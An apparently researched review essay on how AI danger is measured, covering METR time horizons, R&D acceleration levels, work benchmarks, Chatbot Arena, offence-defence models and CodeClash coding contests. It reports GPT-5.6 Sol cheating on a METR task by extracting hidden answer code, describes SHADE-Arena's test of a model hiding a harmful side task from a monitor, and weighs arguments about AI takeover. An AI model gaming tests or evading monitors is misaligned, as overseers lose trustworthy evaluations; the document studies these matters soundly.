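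The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 40 hours into 17 or 92. Faisal reports that the human times for the new set of tasks are mostly estimates, so such errors are a real concern.

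Small choices in the analysis also affect the results. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Doublings of the horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

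### Speeding up AI research

Speeding up AI research is useful work that could be dangerous without anyone having to win a fight, because it could soon lead to much more capable AI. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, therefore proposes defining capability levels by how much a system accelerates the labour of AI research (Greenblatt (2024), *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*).

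An AI gives a Y-fold acceleration if it is as useful to an AI company as having its employees work Y times faster. The company may spend as much on running the AI as on salaries, and it gets time to adapt, such as six months. The baseline is the AI systems publicly available in January 2023.

| Level | Greenblatt's rough guess at what it would be like | Overall speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
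| 3x AI | A fairly junior engineer with enormous knowledge and some glaring weaknesses | About 1.6 times |
| 10x AI | A median engineer at a leading AI company, but faster and more knowledgeable | About 3.2 times |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Better than top experts at virtually all remote work, at least twice as fast and at most five times as expensive | Very unclear |
| Very generally superhuman AI | Far better than people at virtually all mental work | Unpredictable |

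Overall progress speeds up less than labour because it also depends on computing power. Greenblatt's estimate amounts to:

overall speed = 3/5 + 2/5 × (1 + (Y − 1)(1 − b))

In this formula, better software accounts for two fifths of progress, and b is the share of the added speed that researchers lose to scarce computing power. With Y = 3 and b = 1/4, the overall speed is 1.6.

Newsroom America reports that in November 2026 METR published a heavily redacted study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. In Greenblatt's formula, with b still at 1/4, doubling the pace would require a labour acceleration of a little over 4. The formula's inputs were rough guesses from 2024, so this only suggests a level between 3x and 10x.

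Greenblatt also guessed, very tentatively, that a 10x AI would correspond to tasks that take about two days. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is already longer than that. The two scales aren't the same, but the mismatch supports Greenblatt's suspicion that task length may not be the key variable.

Testers can measure parts of this acceleration directly. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up a model-training program. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered a single task and compared two AI models, so it cannot show how much faster researchers are now than in January 2023.

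It is hard to define how much an AI multiplies research labour. One reader pointed out that companies use AI to generate training data and judge answers, and that current training methods might not work at all without it, so a fairly old model might already count as more than doubling research labour. Greenblatt replied by limiting the definition to work that employees would otherwise or typically do. The reader answered that an AI could then score below 2x and still set off very rapid progress if it was extremely good at mass-producing training exercises that no employee would have made.

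### Work that a client would accept

*GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, compares AI directly with professionals. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering, wrote tasks based on their own work. A model produces the document or other file the task requires, and an expert in the same occupation compares it with a professional's version without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Although a model can "win", this is a task measure rather than a contest, because the professional has already finished and cannot respond. Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results with just under 48%, and in March 2026 OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

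The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video production and game development. The average project took a freelancer about 29 hours. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. In the first results, the best system, an agent called Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

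GPT-5 scored about 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, though both are meant to measure paid work. GDPval tasks are much shorter and come with full instructions. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index often require a model to check its own work by eye or ear. These scores are about a year old and don't reflect what the newest models can do, but they show how much the choice of jobs can affect a measure of useful work.

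More recent tests still find that models fall short. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that they could not yet automate its jobs (Mantell and Stewart (2026), *The Epoch Brief*). It later tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those two led Epoch's index of overall capability, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees.

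Tasks that need judgement seem to cause much of the difficulty. METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

In August 2026, Cotra checked her 2026 forecasts in Planned Obsolescence and found a similar contrast. Several AI systems had earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but she thought AI was still far from organising a 100-guest wedding by itself. She also noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

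The gap also appears inside AI companies. OpenAI and Google have published data on the tasks their own staff give to AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, an author and investor, uses these data to calculate time horizons, at 80% success, of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam puts the corresponding estimates based on METR's chart at roughly nine and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

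Those ratios deserve little weight, because the tasks differ and the longer figures are extrapolations. But OpenAI agrees that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original set. A real attack is probably more like the messy work, since the attacker has to find out what the target's systems are and nobody supplies a scoring program. A risk assessment that relies on clean tasks and doesn't allow for this could overstate the danger, even leaving defenders aside.

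### Votes for the better answer

Chatbot Arena, a public website that Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described in a 2024 paper, uses a contest rating system to measure how well models please people. A visitor types any request, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie, and only then learns which models wrote them. The site calculates the models' ratings from all the votes together, using a formula equivalent to Elo's. A 100-point lead means voters should prefer the leader's answer about 64% of the time.

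This method covers requests that no program could score. New requests also keep arriving, so developers cannot simply train on a fixed list of answers. But visitors often can't tell whether an answer is correct, and they may prefer one because it is longer, neatly formatted or flattering. The site's operators responded by offering ratings that adjust for length and formatting.

Developers can also exploit chance by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the highest rating. Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4. Suppose a company enters ten equally good versions, and chance shifts each one's rating with a standard deviation of about 10 points. On average, the highest-rated version will look about 15 points better than it is.

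For risk assessment, a high Arena rating is mainly evidence that people like a model's answers. It might also be a little evidence of skill at persuasion, but it is weak evidence of skill at hacking or biology.

### What work scores leave out

An average over many tasks can hide the one skill that matters for harm. Suppose only five tasks in a set of 100 involve finding flaws in software. A model that completes 80 tasks but none of those five will outrank one that completes 60, including all five, although the second is more useful to a hacker. Real models have uneven strengths too. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's overall index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On the software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164.

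The time horizon hides similar variation. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer needs the whole job done, including the parts the model always fails, while an attacker can choose a plan that uses only what the model does reliably.

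Refusals can lower a model's score without lowering its ability. If a model could complete 90% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses a third of them at random, it will score 60%. Someone who gets around the refusals can still use it to complete 90%, so testers want versions without safeguards. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as the finished model, for METR's pre-release test.

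The same test showed that cheating can be as hard to score as refusing. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. An employer would count a stolen answer as a failure because the work hasn't been done. But it may also be evidence of ability that matters for assessing danger, since an attacker also succeeds by finding a way round the rules, and that evidence is lost if the tester only marks the run as a failure.

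Scores for useful work also don't measure how a model performs against someone trying to stop it. A model that needs ten attempts to find a flaw can get full marks if the tester allows ten, but a defender might notice the second attempt.

### The missing questions

Public benchmarks can also omit dangerous abilities. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared benchmark questions with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lists model capabilities and tendencies that could contribute to large-scale harm, and the study sorted them into 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies.

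The researchers looked at which benchmarks five large AI developers reported, chose five of those benchmarks, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions. The six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 with the capabilities and tendencies each tested. The researchers then tried three AI models as judges and had the one that agreed most with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label the whole collection.

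| Capability in the EU code | Questions found |
|---|---|
| Long-horizon planning | 851 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Most of the questions tested for false statements, unreliability or social bias. Handling images and other media had the most questions of any capability, 9,502, but most of them only described something visual in words and so did not test that capability.

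The judge missed about a quarter of the capability labels that experts had given, so it may have missed a few relevant questions, but it is unlikely to have missed hundreds. The size of the collection is less meaningful than it seems, because the study's count of 115,700 questions for MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, matches the total for the whole dataset, which includes nearly 100,000 training questions that are not part of the test. Removing them would change the percentages, but any counts of zero would stay at zero.

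A bigger limitation is the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics tests because they judged them to have little direct relevance to safety, although one would expect coding tests to measure skills relevant to AI research. They also acknowledge that companies commission specialised, often confidential evaluations from groups such as METR. Their finding therefore applies only to a set of widely reported question-and-answer tests.

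Other tests do cover AI research. METR's time-horizon tasks include RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that was already public when Prandi and colleagues wrote. The evaluation-design task and the pilot with Fable 5 have since covered harder parts of research, including judgement. Whether AI systems can copy themselves is tested less thoroughly, since RepliBench had gone unused for a long time when TakeOverBench launched.

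A test of evading oversight needs an overseer, which ordinary task benchmarks lack. In *SHADE-Arena* (Kutasov, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a model has to finish an ordinary job and a hidden harmful one while a second AI model watches for suspicious behaviour. The first model succeeds only if it completes both jobs without being caught. The second model does not change its methods between attempts, so the test has a fixed opponent.

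## The view that danger depends on the balance between attackers and defenders

Some researchers think no score of a model measures danger on its own, because harm also depends on who can use the model, what they can reach with it and how well prepared their targets are. In SHADE-Arena, for example, a more effective monitor would lower the monitored model's score even though that model's abilities had not changed. These researchers would rather track the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed for a successful attack with those needed to prevent it.

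### Capability and power

This view rests on a distinction between capability and power, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think the word "intelligence" confuses discussions of AI because it covers both. Capability is what a system can do. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and where others resist, it depends on resources, access and opponents as well as on capability. Humans today, for example, have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but their tools and knowledge let them change the planet's climate.

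On this account, people would lose control of AI in two steps. More capable systems would gain power, and powerful systems would then act against human interests. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people who worry about superintelligence are pessimistic about preventing the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, or getting AI systems to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they think people can limit the power that comes with them. For example, a model with the skills to empty a company's bank account cannot do so if it can only draft payments and a person has to approve them.

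Engineers already have many ways to impose such limits. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets access only to what its job requires. A circuit breaker automatically stops a system when it crosses a safety threshold. Both limit the harm a model could do without changing its score on a capability test.

The same reasoning makes Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from phishing for passwords. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message, so they want most defences to be of this kind. They recommend resilience, which includes making attacks less likely to succeed and limiting the damage when they do. They oppose nonproliferation, which means restricting who can get powerful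 AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. In their view, such restrictions would be hard to enforce, leave many users dependent on a few models with the same flaws, and deprive defenders of useful tools.

"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that spreading powerful AI widely would help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could release an uncontrollable system if it is not.

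Their argument also relies on a prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuasion tests often require too little of participants to settle the second point. In one study they discuss, participants in some tests only had to say whether they believed a claim, and in others they were asked to make small sacrifices, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity. High scores on such tests are poor evidence that a model could persuade a technician to commit sabotage.

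*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that both predictions are false or soon will be. The one about forecasting is closer to being refuted, which would require AI to do clearly better than professional teams. The best AI forecasters have roughly caught up with those teams.

In the keynote talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct unless and until some discontinuity, such as AI automating AI research, makes the technology's future effects very different from its past ones. Measures of how much AI speeds up research, such as Greenblatt's levels, therefore matter even to people who think danger depends mostly on defences.

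### People with AI tools against AI alone

An AI that outclassed unaided humans might still lose to humans who had AI tools of their own. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), turn that possibility into an argument:

1. Some goals are short-term, in the sense that people can judge the result on its own merits. A bridge design or a computer program is an example. Others are long-term, such as a company's strategy for the next decade, which nobody can judge confidently until the company has carried it out.
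2. People will have powerful AI systems with only short-term goals. These could write software, find security flaws and check the work of other systems.
3. An AI that tried to take over would need long-term goals, and it would face people equipped with short-term AI. Comparing it with unaided humans is therefore a mistake.
4. To win, it would need an advantage that those people could not match. In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals would have to be powerful.
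5. Such an advantage is unlikely, because the world is chaotic and skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as plans get longer.

In weather forecasting, complex models beat simple rules by a wide margin over a few days, but their advantage shrinks with longer forecasts until the best model does no better than the historical average. Barak and Edelman expect strategy to follow the same pattern. They think an AI engineer might easily outperform a human engineer, while an AI chief executive would have a much smaller advantage over a human one, if any.

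Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish army entrance tests. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored about 1.2 above average but earned a third as much. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scores.

This is weak evidence. In the same data, scores rise with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average for the smallest companies to 0.85 for the largest, which suggests that ability matters more in bigger jobs. We can also infer little from differences among humans about a system far outside the human range.

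The argument from chaos is stronger, but it applies more to elaborate plans than to quick reactions. Nobody can forecast a storm a month ahead, but the crew that notices it first and reacts fastest will still do better. An AI might gain an advantage from speed, or from running many copies at once, without seeing any further ahead than people do. One reader of the essay added that an AI needs to find only one strategy that gives it a large advantage, so the argument has to rule out every such strategy.

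### Agents that work for a week or longer

Barak and Edelman wrote before AI agents could complete long projects, and one of their supporting claims was that such agents would be hard to train. In reinforcement learning, a model that gets a reward only at the end of a task learns little if it seldom reaches the end. If every step carries a 1% risk of a dead end, the model will finish a 100-step task 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts.

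Agents have come much further than this claim suggests. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, can reportedly finish tasks that take a person a working week. But most of these tasks are still short-term in Barak and Edelman's sense, because a computer can check the finished work.

The year-long vending-machine simulation is closer to what Barak and Edelman mean by a long-term goal, because only the final balance counts. They already grant that AI systems can pursue distant goals, and models' results in the simulation support that assumption. The results provide little evidence about the fourth step, because a simulated vending business is far less chaotic than a real economy, and no person with AI tools ran a rival machine.

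In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. They report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. The gap fits Barak and Edelman's prediction about where AI's advantage lies, but it could reflect the limits of current agents rather than a lasting obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with better models.

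The second step has become less secure. Barak and Edelman expected people to get most of AI's benefits from systems that pursue only short-term goals. They accept that training on short episodes could accidentally produce a system with long-term goals, but think preventing this would be easier than aligning a system built to have such goals. But as developers build agents that complete longer jobs, it gets harder to distinguish systems with short-term goals from those with long-term goals.

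The third step assumes that people contribute something to the partnership. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of humans and chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament of this kind seems to have been held since programs became much stronger, presumably because the human had become superfluous. Their argument depends on people still contributing something in business and politics, even if they no longer do in chess.

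The most direct test would be their own thought experiment, in which a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competes against a firm made up entirely of AI. If the all-AI firms won consistently over several years and in several industries, the fourth step would look much more plausible. An agent's success on week-long programming tasks cannot provide that evidence, however many it completes.

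### The risk a model adds

Even if people with AI tools could hold their own in a long struggle, someone might use a model to do serious harm tomorrow. To judge that danger, an assessor has to know what the model adds to the means that attackers already have, and what defenders can do about it. Kapoor and colleagues call the difference marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and set out six steps for estimating it:

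1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of what the model adds, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Suppose criminals attack a group of hospitals 100 times a year and succeed twice. A new model lets them attack 200 times and raises their success rate from 2% to 3%, so they succeed six times, and the marginal risk is four successful attacks a year. If the hospitals respond with better filters that cut the success rate to 1%, the criminals succeed only twice, and the marginal risk falls to zero even though the model's capability hasn't changed.

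Uplift covers only part of this calculation because it usually leaves out the defences an attacker would meet and how those defences might change. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of misuse and found that four, including the studies of cyberattacks and biological weapons, lacked the fourth step altogether. Those four studies could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, although the omission did not make them wrong.

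The clearest marginal risk came from open image models with modest abilities, which people were using to create sexual images of real people without their consent. Many of these models ran on a phone, and anyone could adapt them to a particular victim. Existing defences were weak because the software had already spread and people could get it in several ways. A ranking by general capability would not have put these models near the top.

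For cyberattacks, the same paper found no evidence as of early 2024 that malicious users had automated the search for software flaws with open models. That finding no longer describes the threat, since attackers' use of AI rose sharply in 2026. The paper's optimism also depended on defenders keeping better access than attackers to the best tools for finding flaws, and investing in using them.

### When both sides invest more

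Attackers and defenders can often use the same AI, so a better model may strengthen both. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine whether that makes successful attacks more common. They describe a conflict with a contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of investments by the two sides. The function can then be used to see who benefits when both investments increase but their ratio stays the same.

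Their cyber example concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. If a system has N flaws, the attacker puts in effort A, the defender puts in effort D, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, then:

expected zero days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds. The rest is the share that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort, the results are:

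| Effort by each side | Share of flaws the defender finds | Attacker's expected zero days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 |

When both sides put in more effort, the attacker benefits at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws, but the defender benefits later, because it has fewer left to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. An AI model that doubles both sides' effort from 2 to 4 raises the attacker's expected zero days from 1.6 to 2.4, while one that doubles it from 5 to 10 cuts them from 2.5 to zero. The same improvement in a task score could therefore increase or reduce the danger, depending on where the two sides started.

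The pattern also appears in the paper's model of an invasion. The border has ten points, each side can fit at most one unit of troops at each point, and an attacker must outnumber the defender by more than two to one at a point to break through. If each side has one unit, the defender spreads it across the border and the attacker concentrates on a single point, where the equivalent of 0.8 units gets through. If each side has five, the defender has half a unit at every point, so the attacker can't exceed two to one anywhere and nobody gets through.

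Four conditions together are enough to produce this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a point can stop the attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- At lower levels of investment, the attacker can exploit gaps.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if it succeeds at one or more points, and fails if it fails everywhere.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors can miss and would get in one another's way if a ship fired enough of them to form a wall. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile, and half the missiles that get past hit the ship. Ten missiles against ten interceptors would then produce one hit on average, and 100 against 100 would produce ten, so the ship is worse off when both sides invest more.

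Software may not meet the conditions either. In the zero-day model, a flaw becomes harmless once the defender finds it, and programmers add no new ones. In practice, a hospital that takes months to install a repair can still be attacked through a known flaw. But if automated tools lead both sides to the same flaws, the defender does better than the formula predicts. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-term effect of automated tools ambiguous.

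Some critics doubt that a technology has an offence-defence balance. *You don’t understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a technology's effects depend mostly on strategy and politics, and that even a defensive technology such as anti-missile systems can be destabilising. Garfinkel and Dafoe partly avoid this objection by defining each balance for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. Under that definition, no single figure can describe the balance for AI, or even for cyber. Someone assessing a model would need the balance for a specific case, such as criminals trying to extort small hospitals. Experiments that give attackers and defenders the same model can supply only part of that information.

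Death rates in wars show no clear long-run trend despite centuries of new weapons, which some people find reassuring. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance between attackers and defenders. Attacks could become much easier while deaths stayed low, for example if governments avoided war because they feared retaliation.

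### Time to prepare

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives both sides their tools at the same time. In practice, defenders may get some warning. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls this period an adaptation buffer. It is the gap between a dangerous capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability, and good forecasting can make it longer:

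adaptation buffer = date the capability becomes widely available − date people can clearly see it coming

The buffer exists because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly once someone has reached it. Toner says a task that first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She thinks permanent nonproliferation would fail for the same reason. She compares it to trying to control nuclear weapons if they needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

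For example, Toner would use the time to help power companies and water utilities improve their security, to set up disease monitoring, and to stockpile protective equipment. Many of these measures don't involve AI. She supports delaying the release of open models with new dangerous capabilities, because a delay gives defenders more time. Better tests also help, by letting evaluators foresee a capability earlier. If evaluators foresee a capability six months before it appears, and open models match it eight months after it appears, defenders have 14 months.

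Task measures therefore have an important role even in this view, which denies that they measure danger. A dangerous-capability evaluation with no defenders can't show whether an attack would succeed, but defenders can use it to learn what to prepare for. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly presents adaptation as a complement to changing what AI systems can do.

The buffer may be short. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the most advanced and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. Toner herself is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive within a few years.

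She also excludes takeover by AI systems themselves. An adaptation buffer protects people from criminals who have to wait for a capability to spread, but a misaligned system at the frontier would have the capability from the start.

### Slow defenders, single successes and delegated defence

The argument that AI will spread slowly through the economy can weaken the case for resilience. A hospital has to find money, test new software and train its staff before it can defend itself with AI, whereas a criminal can start using a model the day it comes out. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers can skip this slow process. They base their argument about misuse on the offence-defence balance instead, and warn that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk.

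People who hold this view find some reassurance in history. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws faster than any human. Defenders used the same tools, with better access to their own systems than attackers had, and security improved. But the transition was rough, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

To make slow adoption a decisive objection, critics would have to show that the most dangerous targets need longer to prepare than the buffer allows, even with public money and help. If open models catch up in six months and a hospital needs 18 months to replace its systems, the hospital is exposed for a year. A rise in attacks would not be enough to prove the objection, because Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts early gains for attackers even where defenders eventually win. Critics would need evidence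 that the attackers' advantage was persisting or growing.

Another reply is that an attacker needs to succeed only once, so a defender has to stop every attack. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and AI lets attackers make many attempts with less effort. The zero-day formula also supports this reply. If an attacker and a defender put equal effort into searching for 1,000 flaws and each finds 99% of them, the attacker still finds about ten that the defender missed.

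Defenders can respond by adding layers of protection. If an attacker has to get through three independent barriers, each of which stops 90% of attempts, only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and 100 attempts have a less than 10% chance of producing any success. An attacker who gets through the first barrier may also trigger an alarm at the second. But these figures assume that getting past one barrier doesn't make it easier to get past the others. If the barriers shared a weakness, so that any attempt that got past one got past all three, each attempt would have a 10% chance of success, the same as with a single barrier.

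The asymmetry is decisive only if a single success causes harm that society cannot contain. Releasing a pathogen that spreads between people might cause such harm, but breaking into one company usually does not, because the company can disconnect machines and restore its data. For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan point to steps that defenders can still block, such as obtaining materials and specialised equipment. Critics would have to show that AI could get an attacker past those steps too, or that the remaining obstacles were too weak to stop an attack.

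Defenders could also stop outside attackers by handing control to their own AI. A security team that must respond within seconds, for example, may let an AI system change passwords, install software fixes and shut down servers without asking anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that when a person has to approve every action, people tend to approve actions without real review, or a less safe competitor wins. They expect auditing, monitoring and limited access to preserve human control with less burden than approving every action, and they think businesses will want that control because unreliable AI loses money.

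That expectation is least likely to hold where losing a conflict would be worse than an occasional accident. An army that fears an enemy's faster weapons might accept risks that a bank would not, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. Also, if thousands of organisations gave the same model control of their defences, one flaw or harmful disposition in that model could affect them all.

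The objection from delegation would be decisive only if two things were shown. The first is that defenders who keep their AI tools within narrow limits consistently lose to attackers who don't, which is close to the fourth step that Barak and Edelman reject. The second is that AI systems given broad control would misuse it, or let an attacker seize it, in ways that monitoring failed to catch. A high score at defending a network would show neither, and might encourage people to delegate more.

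## Do models that complete tasks well also win contests?

Contests between models give some evidence on whether the skills used in useful work also help against an opponent. So far, a model's rank can change a lot between a task and a contest, but it can change just as much between two contests or two sets of tasks.

### Programs that fight other programs

Programming is one of the most heavily tested kinds of useful work, and CodeClash turns it into a contest. Yang and colleagues chose eight models from 2025 that did well on ordinary coding benchmarks. The models wrote programs to play six games, including poker, the tank battle RoboCode, and BattleSnake, in which snakes try to survive on a grid.

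A tournament between two models lasts 15 rounds, and each round has three steps:

1. Each model gets up to 30 turns to edit its own code. It cannot see its rival's.
2. The two programs play each other, and the one with the higher score wins the round.
3. Both models receive the records of the games. They remember nothing else from earlier rounds except what they wrote into their own code folders.

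Every pair of models played ten tournaments in each game, for a total of 1,680 tournaments. The Elo ratings were:

| Model | Overall | BattleSnake | Core War | Halite | Poker | RoboCode | RobotRumble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | 1470 | 1641 | 1408 | 1248 | 1361 | 1423 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | 1339 | 1199 | 1522 | 1599 | 1409 | 1293 |
| o3 | 1343 | 1357 | 1348 | 1576 | 1277 | 1338 | 1309 |
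| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 | 1253 | 1339 | 1111 | 1233 | 1033 | 1361 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1200 | 1369 | 926 | 1185 | 1429 | 1217 | 1092 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | 1115 | 1043 | 1186 | 978 | 1315 | 1044 |
| Grok Code Fast | 1004 | 833 | 1170 | 824 | 886 | 1033 | 1016 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 952 | 860 | 929 | 784 | 945 | 890 | 1057 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 led overall and in three of the games, but it came fourth in poker, behind the smaller GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 351 points in poker, which implies that GPT-5 should win about 88% of their tournaments.

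More than 85% of the models' commands ran successfully, and the models usually recovered from an error on the next try. They were worse at learning from their losses. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the models' working records, and its judgements matched those of human readers in 88–94% of cases, depending on the question. In almost 80% of rounds, nothing o3 had looked at supported the changes it made. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about a fifth. Yet o3 finished third, so whether a model based its changes on evidence and tested them doesn't explain much of who won.

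Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall, but less than a third of the rounds that followed a loss. o3 won 65% overall and 26% after a loss. After five losses in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won the next round less than 15% of the time, and every other model less than 10%. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models can't rethink a failing strategy.

That may be true, but a player who never changed could produce the same numbers. Suppose a model that never changes wins 95% of its rounds against two thirds of its rivals and 20% against the rest. It wins 70% of rounds overall. But it wins only 28% of the rounds that follow a loss, because most of its losses are to the stronger rivals and it faces the same rival in the next round. To show that models adapt badly, a tester would have to compare their win rate after a loss with that of an equally strong player who does adapt.

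A smaller experiment tested adaptation more directly. Three of the models played Core War, in which programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer. Each model could read the code its rival had used in the previous round and use it to prepare a counter-strategy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened the rival's code in 99% of rounds, and its share of rounds won fell by about two percentage points. GPT-5 opened it in 13% of rounds, and its share rose by about eight points. Reading the code more often did not help the models win.

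### Opponents written by people

Yang and colleagues also tested models against human-written programs, 58 for RobotRumble and 264 for Core War. They ranked each set into a ladder by playing every program against every other. A model starts with the code of the weakest program and climbs the ladder, playing seven rounds against each opponent. It has to win the last round and several of the others to advance. Since the human programs never change, the ladder is closer to a task measure than to a contest.

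| Model | Overall Elo against models | RobotRumble ladder (58) | Core War ladder (264) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | 43 | 205 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | 51 | 201 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1200 | 57 | 260 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | 54 | 233 |

Each ladder score is the rank of the strongest human program the model beat in its best of five runs. Higher ranks are better, because the paper's appendix orders the programs from weakest (1) to strongest and counts a move from 260 to 262 as an improvement. GPT-5 mini therefore came close to the top of both ladders, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped well short.

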